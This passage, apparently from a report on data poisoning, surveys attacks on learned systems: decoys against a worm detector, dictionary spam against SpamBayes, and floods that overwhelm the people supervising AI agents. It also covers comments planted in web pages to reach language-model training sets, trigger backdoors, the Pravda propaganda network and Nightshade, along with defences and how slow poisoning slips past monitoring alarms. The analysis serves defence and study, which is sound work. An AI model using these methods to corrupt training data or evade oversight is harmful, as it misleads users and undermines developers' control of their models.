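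The flood can also do harm even if every label is right. Before the attack, 20% of the held messages were phishing, but during it only 2% are. Suppose the filter uses this share as its starting estimate, and a new message has wording that is 20 times as common in phishing as in legitimate mail. With the old share, the odds of phishing are $20 \times 0.2/0.8 = 5$, or a probability of 83%. With the new share, the odds for the same message are $20 \times 0.02/0.98 \approx 0.41$, or a probability of 29%.

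MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* also covers floods of requests that overwhelm the people who supervise AI agents. An employee who gets 40 approval requests an hour can spend 90 seconds on each, but 400 requests leave nine seconds for each. MITRE rates the technique only "Feasible" and lists the wasted time as the harm. If the developer later trains the agent on the actions people approved, the actions approved in haste also become examples of good behaviour.

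### Decoys for a worm detector

The first experiments on this kind of attack involved worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer over a network. A firewall can block a worm if the firewall has a signature for it, a pattern of bytes that occurs in the worm's traffic and rarely elsewhere. Some worms rewrite most of themselves with every copy, but a few bytes must stay the same for the break-in to work. Polygraph, the signature generator that researchers misled in 2006, looked for those bytes by comparing suspicious traffic with ordinary traffic.

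Polygraph's makers expected some harmless traffic to end up among the suspicious samples, and reported that the program could cope with noise levels of at least 80%. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) tested what happens when an attacker designs the noise. In the simulation, each copy of the worm was sent with one or two decoys. A decoy resembled the copy it accompanied but lacked the bytes that every copy had to share. Systems that collect suspicious traffic would normally take in both, since both came from the same infected machine.

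Polygraph grouped its samples by repeatedly merging the two whose common pattern was rarest in ordinary traffic. Two copies of the worm shared only a few fixed bytes, while each copy shared longer random strings with its decoy. Polygraph therefore tended to pair a copy with its decoy and learn a pattern that no other copy contained. The decoys also included fragments of ordinary web requests, to corrupt a second kind of signature that scored traffic by adding up many small clues. In one test with ten worm copies and ten decoys, a score threshold low enough to catch the worm also flagged 11.74% of harmless traffic, and any higher threshold missed every copy.

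To succeed, the attack had to spoil all three kinds of signature that Polygraph could produce. With one decoy per worm copy (50% noise), it spoiled all three in 44% of runs with one set of decoys and 20% with another. Polygraph therefore still found at least one useful signature in most of these runs, although the scoring kind failed at least 90% of the time. With two decoys per copy (67% noise), the attack spoiled all three in 62% and 85% of runs, respectively. Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version of Polygraph from its published description because the original was not available.

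A better test for suspicious traffic would keep out the decoys, but Newsome, Karp and Song, who made Polygraph, showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that this would not be enough. They assumed that every sample in the suspicious pool was a copy of the worm. The worm carried 400 extra features that it did not need, and Polygraph put them all into the signature because they appeared in every sample. The attacker then left out one feature, so the signature no longer matched. Once Polygraph had corrected the signature using the new version, the attacker left out another.

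Newsome and colleagues calculated the cost of the delay for a worm that picks addresses at random, with a million vulnerable computers and a defender who watches 1,000 addresses. By the time the defender has collected $s$ samples, the worm has infected roughly

$$1 - 0.999^s$$

of the vulnerable computers, if nothing has blocked it. Without the extra features, the defender needs about five samples, by which time the worm has infected 0.5% of them, or 4,990. With 400 features to discard, the defender needs 400 samples and the worm reaches 33%, or 330,000. This is a model, but it favours the defender, since it assumes that everyone receives each new signature instantly.

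Hamsa, a later signature generator, stopped adding features once a signature caused few enough false alarms on ordinary traffic. This helped against a version of the attack in which each worm copy carried a random selection of the extra features. After 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of worm copies in a setting where Polygraph missed 70%. An attacker who could also add noise to the suspicious pool could still delay Hamsa by influencing which features it chose first. Newsome and colleagues thought a more promising approach was to run the vulnerable program and watch which parts of the input broke it, because this would exclude features with no effect. That requires a monitored copy of the software, which is harder to deploy than a program that only looks at network traffic.

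### A dictionary sent to a spam filter

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The aim was to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its users would switch it off. The attack emails were spam and were correctly labelled as such, so a check of the labels would have found no errors.

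SpamBayes bases the spam score of each word on the ratio

$$\frac{a}{a + b},$$

where $a$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $b$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. Say the filter trains on 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which counts strongly in a message's favour. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain "invoice", the score rises to 0.52, and the word becomes useless as a sign of legitimate mail. By putting a whole dictionary into each message, the attacker does this to nearly every word at once.

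Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on a set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, 1% of the messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails contained the 90,000 most common words in a collection of online discussion posts. This list worked better than a standard English dictionary because it included slang and misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the attack because it counts messages, and the attack emails were very long. At 204 emails, or 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the poison rate was about 86% by word count. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, though an attacker might get a similar effect from a shorter list of common words.

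They also tried to block one particular email, as a dishonest contractor might to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. When they added 100 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000 and guessed half the target's words correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. In a larger attack, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of targets. The paper gives the size of that attack both as 300 emails and as 16% of the training mail, which can't both be right for a mailbox of 5,000.

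These results don't transfer directly to modern filters. SpamBayes relied entirely on word counts, but even in 2008 some filters, such as SpamAssassin, used a learned score as only one of several tests. An attack that ruins the learned score leaves the other tests working.

### What Tay repeated and what it learned

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. The public evidence does not fully support the common use of Tay as the standard example of a model poisoned by its users.

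Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever a user told it to. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed from public threads how users of the message board 4chan found it. They had been trying to provoke Tay since 11 that morning, with little effect. At about 16:50 one user found the command, and five minutes later another posted instructions. Many of the worst messages came from this function, which required no learning.

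The blogger first wrote that Tay also added the repeated text to its language system and reused it later. He withdrew this claim the same day, after searching for later uses and finding none. He found one offensive statement that nobody had asked Tay to repeat, which linked a comedian's atheism to Hitler. To him it looked like a program joining related words without understanding them, which could happen without any poisoning. He had no access to Tay's code and could search only the messages that were still public.

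Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a critical oversight. PCWorld noted that the company did not explain how the attack worked, and that many people believed Tay learned the phrases it repeated. The ATLAS record of the case, reproduced on the website PromptRiskDB, presents that belief as fact and attributes the skewing of Tay's dataset to the repeat function. Proving it would require showing that phrases one user fed to Tay came out later, unprompted, in conversations with others. The public threads are not enough to settle the question, though Microsoft's logs might be.

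A less famous chatbot provides a clearer case of learning, though the only evidence is its developer's account. He wrote on a programmers' forum that his bot became racist a day or two after he switched it on. He used the logs to trace the racist language to one especially hostile user. The bot improved over the following months as it talked to other people, but it still occasionally made racist remarks.

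### Limits on accounts and sources

A rate limit is the obvious first defence. If Larkspur holds at most 20 messages a day from any one account for review and rejects the rest, the attacker needs 135 accounts to keep up a flood of 2,700. The limit takes almost no resources to run, but it will also reject legitimate mail, such as odd-looking payslips that a payroll company sends to hundreds of customers at once. Larkspur can use account reputation to make exceptions for such senders, for example by setting a higher limit for an address that has sent harmless mail for a year. This puts honest new senders at a disadvantage, and an attacker can still get the higher limit by ageing accounts in advance or stealing old ones.

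Larkspur can also cap how much of the training data comes from one source. This would have limited how much the chatbot learned from a single hostile user. Larkspur should cap the number of messages as well as the percentage. With 10,000 new training messages a week, a 1% cap lets one sender contribute 100. If the firm grows and collects 100,000 a week, the same cap allows 1,000, although an attack may need no more examples than before.

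The difficulty is deciding what counts as one source. An attacker can use many addresses, but the messages may still have something in common. PromptRiskDB records that the ransomware variants uploaded to VirusTotal shared 74% to 98% of their code and had identical compile times. Grouping by compile time would have put them all under one cap, even if they had come from different accounts. An attacker who knows about this check can vary the compile times. Caps also do little against a crowd like the one that targeted Tay, in which each person sends only a few messages. Caps discard good data too, since one careful customer may supply a large share of a small firm's genuine phishing reports.

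### Waiting before retraining

Delaying training gives other evidence time to arrive. If Larkspur keeps new messages out of training for two weeks, customers may report some of the phishing that analysts released by mistake, and the firm can correct the labels first. The analysts may also notice the flood and remove everything that came with it. However, the filter will not have been trained on the last two weeks' phishing, so a three-day campaign will be over before the filter can learn from it.

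Larkspur might try to avoid that drawback by delaying only mail labelled "legitimate" and learning from confirmed phishing immediately. This would leave it open to the attack used on SpamBayes, in which every poisoned email was correctly labelled as spam.

Polygraph used a delay of this kind. It took its examples of ordinary traffic from an old recording, made before the attacker was likely to know which weakness the worm would exploit, so the attacker could no longer hide copies of the worm among them. But Newsome and colleagues pointed out that a patient attacker doesn't need to know the weakness in advance. The attacker can send harmless traffic with some unusual features, wait until it is old enough to enter the recording, and later build a worm that shares some of those features. A signature that relies on the shared features then also flags the planted traffic, so it appears to raise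 too many false alarms to be usable. A longer delay doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can start earlier.

### Reading a sample

During the flood, Larkspur's analysts can't read every message, but they can stop labelling the ones they haven't read. If they read a random 320 of the 3,000 held messages and train only on those, the share of wrong labels falls back to 2% for both phishing and legitimate mail. The filter then gets about 32 phishing examples from the queue in a working week, down from 300. Larkspur must also decide what to do with the unread mail, since legitimate messages such as order confirmations would otherwise stay stuck in the queue.

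Sampling works better if the firm groups similar messages first. Suppose software finds that the 2,700 flood messages resemble each other. The analysts have time to read 320 messages, so they can read 20 from the flood and all 300 of the others, and no ordinary phishing goes unread.

The attacker can respond by hiding phishing messages in the flood. If 27 of the 2,700 similar messages are phishing, a sample of 20 will miss all of them about 82% of the time. Larkspur should therefore not treat 20 harmless-looking messages as enough reason to release the whole group or train on it. It could hold the group for longer, or deliver the messages with their links disabled.

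### Training with and without the new data

Nelson and colleagues proposed a direct test called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). A developer trains the filter with and without a new message, compares the results on mail with known labels, and rejects the message if it makes the results too much worse. The researchers averaged the results of five trials, each with 20 training messages and 50 test messages. Half of each set was legitimate mail.

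They ran the test on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven kinds of dictionary attack, 15 times each. Each attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 such errors. A threshold between these two values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. When someone on the SpamBayes mailing list suggested that the filter adopt the test, Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his own filter by hand.

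The experiment was very small, and the attack messages were extreme. The test also failed to distinguish ordinary spam from messages designed to block one particular email. Those messages were meant to affect an email that had not arrived yet, so the damage did not show on the mail the developer had for testing. Larkspur would have the same problem with a flood that taught its filter to accept fake tax-refund emails, unless its test messages included some.

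The amount of computation depends on the kind of model. If Larkspur tested 10,000 new messages a week this way, it would need 100,000 tiny training runs, which is manageable for a filter that counts words. A neural network can't learn much from 20 messages, so the firm would have to train it on far more and test messages in batches, such as all the mail from one group of senders.

Larkspur can test a batch in two ways, and each can miss poison. It can train on everything except that batch, but if two batches contain the same poison, leaving out only one may change nothing. It can instead add each batch separately to a set of trusted data. This would reveal the poison in either batch, but would miss poison that works only when several batches are combined.

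### A fixed test set and slow poisoning

The last defence is a set of trusted test messages that never enter training. Larkspur could have two people check 2,000 messages, including extra examples of the phishing that would hurt its customers most, and run every new version of the filter on them. If a version does worse than an agreed limit, the firm goes back to the previous one. It must also remove the suspect messages from the training data, or the next training run will produce the same bad filter.

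The model used for comparison matters as much as the test messages. Many teams would compare each new model with the one it replaces. Suppose Larkspur does this and raises an alarm if the share of test phishing that the filter catches falls by more than one percentage point in a week. An attacker who lowers it by 0.8 points a week never sets off the alarm, because each model is compared with one that was already slightly poisoned. A filter that started at 95% is down to 87% after ten weeks and about 74% after six months. RONI has a similar weakness, since each week's batch may do too little damage to be rejected.

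If Larkspur compares each model with the original 95% and sets a limit of two points, the alarm goes off in the third week, when the total loss reaches 2.4 points. Rolling back one week would restore a filter 1.6 points worse than the original, so Larkspur has to keep older models and the data that went with them.

A fixed test set gets out of date, however, because phishing changes. A good filter may score worse on two-year-old messages because it has adapted to new ones. If Larkspur keeps replacing the test messages, it loses its fixed point of comparison. It can also run an old version of the filter on new messages that trusted staff have checked. The old version should normally do worse on recent phishing than one with six more months of training. If it does better, changes in the phishing can't easily explain the result, and the firm should look at what the newer version learned in those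 six months.

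## Content planted on web pages for crawlers to collect

Unlike someone who floods a phishing filter with mail, someone who plants text on a web page can't be sure that it will reach any model. Before a model can train on the text, a crawler has to visit the page, a program has to extract the text from the page's code, and the page has to pass the developer's filters. The pretraining experiments described earlier skipped these steps.

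### From a comment box to a training set

Graf and colleagues, whose planted preferences between rival companies faded in fine-tuning, also estimated how often planted text would reach a training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered}).$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The added text is captured if it appears in the plain text that a program extracts from the page. The last factor is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

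The researchers applied the method to comment sections, which let strangers write on sites they don't own. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Starting from a million crawled pages, their figures work out as follows:

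| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the overall chance of inclusion is about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try

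$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages. The paper's introduction gives the chance of inclusion as 0.15%, which would lower the number to about 167,000, but the figures for the separate steps support 0.13%.

Most of those 190,000 attempts would be on pages with no comment section, which an attacker could skip. About 4% of the comments that appear on crawled pages reach the training set, so about 6,300 such comments would be enough. Getting them to appear is harder than the 3.4% suggests. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% accepted comments without an account. They posted comments only on their own test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with settings that allowed anonymous posting. A saved page doesn't show whether a spam filter or moderator on the live site would have deleted the comment.

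It is also doubtful that 250 comments would be enough. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents contained 420,000 poisoned tokens, while 250 comments of this length would contain only about 12,500. Graf and colleagues didn't test whether that is enough to change a model. The smallest dose they gave their largest model was roughly 520,000 poisoned tokens, or about 10,000 comments. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to place that many. Most of the preference that resulted from this dose also disappeared in fine-tuning.

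An attacker would reach 0.13% of crawled pages only by commenting on every page that allows it, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The wording of the planted comments made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but survival did not significantly improve. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a short comment on a long page has little effect on the result. This limits what an attacker can gain by polishing the text, but it also means that the filters hardly check the comments.

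All these figures come from one set of filters designed for English. A company with its own crawler and stricter rules might let in far less, and a developer working in another language would have to replace at least the English filter.

### Why adverts did not get through

Adverts also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't collect this text. None of the more than one million advertising slots they examined, on 330,567 archived pages, contained a text advert. About 93% were empty placeholders, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, which the crawler doesn't do.

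A crawler that behaves like a browser does little better. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages with such a crawler, three-quarters of the advert slots held a frame from another site, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page. Another 5.6% held readable text, none of it written by advertisers. Two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google generates when no advert fills the slot, and the rest was stray program code. The study left out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text and a crawler would read like any other article.

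### What rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of it in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| What they planted | What they looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
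|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated question | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful request with a trigger, and an answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore works well against backdoors that depend on an odd string. It works poorly against false claims, because a paraphraser is supposed to keep the meaning of a text. Surviving claims may even look more reliable because they now read like an encyclopedia. Rewriting billions of pages also takes a lot of computation, and the paraphrasing model can introduce its own mistakes.

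### The Pravda network

The largest known campaign that may be aimed at crawlers is the Pravda network (unrelated to the newspaper *Pravda*), a group of sites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network had 150 sites, which copied all their material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It has since grown, and Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA* reports 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025.

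Few people seem to read the Pravda network's sites. The Decoder cited an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, inferred that the sites may be written for machines and called this "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent". There is some evidence that Russian propagandists have this intent. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide, but he had an interest in making the idea sound effective.

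NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, quoted Dougan's speech in a March 2025 audit report. It had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, 48% of answers identified the story as disinformation and 18% were inconclusive.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the interpretation later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, repeating each prompt four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

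The 34 citations came almost entirely from prompts about obscure claims. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of them and the researchers' equally narrow ones produced 20. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had run into "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would also have appeared in answers about widely reported claims.

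That argument is not fully convincing. Someone who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to publish on subjects that nobody else covers, where a few pages can dominate. If this worked, it would produce the same pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. They acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose, and Lawfare treats neglected topics and deliberate seeding as causes that can operate together. The study is more convincing on scale, where it argues that an ordinary user who asks about a well-covered event is unlikely to get a Pravda story back.

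Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The Decoder's breakdown separates the two, but without the prompts and coding rules, nobody else can check how NewsGuard sorted the answers.

### Learned text and retrieved text

Both audits tested chatbots that can search the web and may fetch several pages to read along with a question. Like prompt injection, planted content that reaches a chatbot through search is not data poisoning. It is easier to fix, because a company can drop a site from its search results the same day, but blocking the site won't remove a claim that the model learned in training.

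A developer can often tell whether a model learned a false claim in training or found it through search by asking the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it came from the search. If it remains, the model may have learned it, but it may also just be agreeing with a leading question. Including some invented claims that no website has ever made shows how often the model does this. Dates help too, since a model can't have learned about an event that took place after its training data ended.

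Neither audit reports such a comparison, so neither shows that Pravda articles changed a model's parameters. The commentary doesn't show this either. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) lists the Pravda network among four main cases of data poisoning, but says only that its material may later enter training data or come up in retrieval.

The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by giving them a full list of its pages. A single release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if one release included all the articles, they would be 0.002% of it. They could still make up much of what the archive contains on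 a subject that few others have written about.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned these articles, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has training data that ends in December 2023, before most of them appeared. DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest.

- The model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
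- It reproduced none of the material that DFRLab tried from Reliable Russian News, a site in the Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It reproduced nothing from the articles of Glassbridge, a network of sites that distributes Chinese state media. Those pages load their text with program code that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive had saved them empty. But the model did recall a Chinese state broadcaster's press release almost word for word, and press releases on Glassbridge sites are in plain text that the crawler can read.

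The RT result shows that the text was in the training data, perhaps through copies on other sites. It does not show that the model would present the story as true when asked about it, because continuing an article is a different task from answering a question. The failure with Reliable Russian News is weak evidence that its pages were absent from the training data, since models rarely memorise a page that appears there only once. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) gave their own model the first halves of 965 documents known to be in its training data. On average, its continuations were worded differently from the originals. One exception was an Estonian medical text that appeared several times in the training data. Meta may therefore have trained Llama on thousands of pages from the Doppelgänger site without this test being able to detect it.

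DFRLab nevertheless writes that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites as evidence the 250-document result, which concerned gibberish after a trigger. Developers have reason to filter an archive that contains propaganda, but the prediction that it will skew models needs to be tested on models. DFRLab's method should also work on Pravda articles as new open models with later training data appear.

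### The evidence from 2026

Most of the newer studies are about retrieval. Pplware reports that NewsGuard tested chatbots on five Pravda stories in January 2026 and that they repeated the stories as true in half of cases. The earlier rate was 33%, but the rise may not mean much because the test used so few stories, and they were presumably different from the earlier ones. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in the same month on ten false claims from the news in general and found a rate of a little over 28%.

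A chatbot's answer about a false claim seems to depend on the language used. France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false rumour that a Danish student had died in an attack on a flying school in Ukraine. According to Pplware, Copilot called the rumour false in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene. This was only one question, but the result fits the idea of data voids, because fewer reliable sites would have debunked the rumour in the smaller languages.

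The research group Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models to see how they handled claims by a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the outlet's claims, and 52% rejected them outright, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Demos calls the tactic "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of search. The German broadcaster NDR found far less when it looked for citations. Chatbots in its test cited the Pravda network in two of 30 queries, although the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

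The highest rates come from a study that deliberately looked for data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, October 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60%, while Mistral did so in 20% and presented it as true in 48%.

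One question was whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye. Mistral gave eight answers, which ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Several dated the news to August 2026, only two months before GDI published, so the claim almost certainly came from a search.

GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its search. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one answer with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the list.

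The list may have made so little difference because other sites carried the same stories. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the marked results, because mainstream sites carried such content too. Similarly, a developer who blocks the Pravda sites from a crawl could still collect their stories from other sites.

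### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly because they object to companies training on their work. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and others at the University of Chicago described in 2023 and released in January 2024. It works much like the clean-label attack with the fish and the dog, but artists run it and the target is an image generator. Nightshade alters a picture of a dog, still captioned "dog", so that its internal features resemble those of a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

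The researchers reported that fewer than 100 such images could corrupt the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for one prompt. As with false pages about an uncommon drug, the poisoned images compete only with clean examples of the same subject. The damage also spread to related words, such as "puppy" and "husky".

Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies will pay artists for licences, not to break image generators. They present it as a last resort against crawlers that ignore robots.txt, a file in which a site can ask crawlers to stay away.

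In 2025 Hanna Foerster and others published LightShed, a program that detects Nightshade images and removes most of the protection. They trained it on pictures with and without Nightshade's changes so that it could estimate the changes and subtract them. In their tests it recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. A developer could use it to clean the pictures and train on them, or to exclude them from training, as many of the artists want. Nightshade's makers had warned from the start that it might not stay effective. Nightshade's laboratory results show what it can do to an undefended model, but not that it has damaged a commercial one.

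Crawler traps waste crawlers' time. Nepenthes, released in January 2025 by a programmer calling himself Aaron B., generates an endless maze of slow-loading pages that link only to each other. It can also fill the pages with random nonsense for models to train on. Aaron B. was angry that AI companies' crawlers overloaded websites and ignored robots.txt. He told the news site Ars Technica that the trap had caught the major crawlers and that only OpenAI's had escaped. OpenAI said that it respected robots.txt and designed its systems to withstand such efforts.

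A crawler can limit how many pages it takes from one site, and ordinary quality filters should remove most random babble, so traps like this probably do more to waste crawlers' time than to poison data. Aaron B. warns that Nepenthes can make a site that uses it disappear from search engines, because it doesn't separate search crawlers from AI crawlers. The site's owner also pays for the computing that keeps the maze running.

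Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, introduced a milder version called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. When it detects a crawler that ignores a site owner's wishes, it wastes the crawler's effort by leading it through pages written by AI. The company said that AI crawlers sent it more than 50 billion requests a day, and that blocking them only prompted their operators to change tactics. The maze also helps Cloudflare identify crawlers, since no person would follow several such links in a row. Cloudflare filled the pages with true scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation.

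*The Register* reported in January 2026 that a project called Poison Fountain asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to computer code with subtle errors. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage the systems that learn from the web. A participant told the publication anonymously that five people were involved, some employed by large American AI companies. The article did not include any measurements of harm to models. The project also faces the problem that HALFLIFE describes, because its code has to get through extraction and filtering, and developers can test code by running it.

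If protests of this kind did work, they might harm open projects and smaller developers more than the largest companies. DFRLab notes that these projects and developers are more likely to rely on public crawls and less likely to filter them rigorously. People who later used a model trained on faulty code would get the errors in their own programs. Unlike the Pravda network, which encourages crawling, some sites withdraw from crawls without poisoning anything, and this also changes what models learn. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) found that some kinds of news site block crawlers more than others, which may leave training sets with a larger share of low-quality or polarised text.

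### What a developer can do with a crawl

An allow-list admits only sources that somebody has approved. It keeps out the Pravda sites, crawler traps and most new domains, but it also removes the hobby sites, local papers and personal pages that make a web crawl more varied than a library of reference works. The loss is worst in small languages. Bergmanis and colleagues built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model, for 34 European languages, and had so little Latvian text that they trained on it more than twice. Removing half of that text with an allow-list would do much more harm than the same cut in English. An allow-list would also admit planted comments on any approved site that lets users post them.

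A blocklist discards less useful text but lets more planted content through. For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues looked through the 300 most frequent domains in each language and blocked known disinformation sites in every language, including the Pravda network and outlets banned in the EU. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They sorted that text into 200 topics by its vocabulary and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. They reasoned that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so Russian pages about them mostly give the state's view.

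The deletion removes honest history and exiled journalists' reports along with the propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that their strict filtering of Russian may also have removed cultural detail, such as forum discussions, from the model's training data. They did not have the resources to train a second model without the filter, so nobody knows how much propaganda the filter kept out of the model's answers.

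Judging each page by its content would be more precise. In the SWARM tests, the best language model reached an F1 score of 0.73. A classifier would get that score if 73% of the pages it flagged supported propaganda and it found 73% of all the pages that did. Smaller models often flagged pages that only discussed a narrative, such as fact-checks. Propaganda is much rarer in a general crawl than in these search results, so a larger share of the flagged pages would be flagged wrongly.

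A cap on pages per domain stops a single site from dominating a dataset. A cap of 2,000 would cut the English Pravda site from 40,000 articles to 2,000. But a network of 370 sites could still supply 740,000, so the developer should also look for sites that share an owner, a page design or most of their text, and cap them as a group. The same cap would cut a newspaper archive of 500,000 articles to 2,000, so large trusted sources need exceptions. Caps don't stop planted comments, because an attacker can spread them over thousands of unrelated sites.

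Graf and colleagues suggest that the extraction program should recognise comments and either remove them or filter them separately, while keeping the main text of each page. Removing all comments loses readers' corrections, informal language and many practical answers, and on a forum the posts are the whole content. A more selective rule would drop comments only from sites that accept them without an account. Graf and colleagues also propose comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls to flag pages with new comments. Popular pages gain honest comments all the time, so this would be more useful for choosing what to inspect than for deciding what to delete.

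Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, works against campaigns that copy the same material many times, but how much it catches depends on whether it compares whole documents or smaller passages. In the HALFLIFE tests, a filter for duplicate documents made no difference, because two pages with the same comment under different articles are not duplicates. Bergmanis and colleagues compared paragraphs instead. Their program marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared, and discards the document if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. This can catch a pasted comment or a lightly edited article, but not the same claim in new words. It also removes passages that people repeat for good reasons, such as quotations and standard legal wording.

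Comparing paragraphs across a whole corpus takes a lot of computing power. Bergmanis and colleagues could do it for most of their languages, but for French and German they had to check each source separately, which misses paragraphs repeated across sources. Their English data was too large to check this way, so they relied on whatever deduplication the makers of the original datasets had done.

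## Accepting an open dataset

Many developers download a dataset that somebody else assembled instead of running their own crawl. They accept that person's decisions about what to collect, block and delete, and they also have to trust everyone who could have changed the data since.

### Lists of addresses and snapshots

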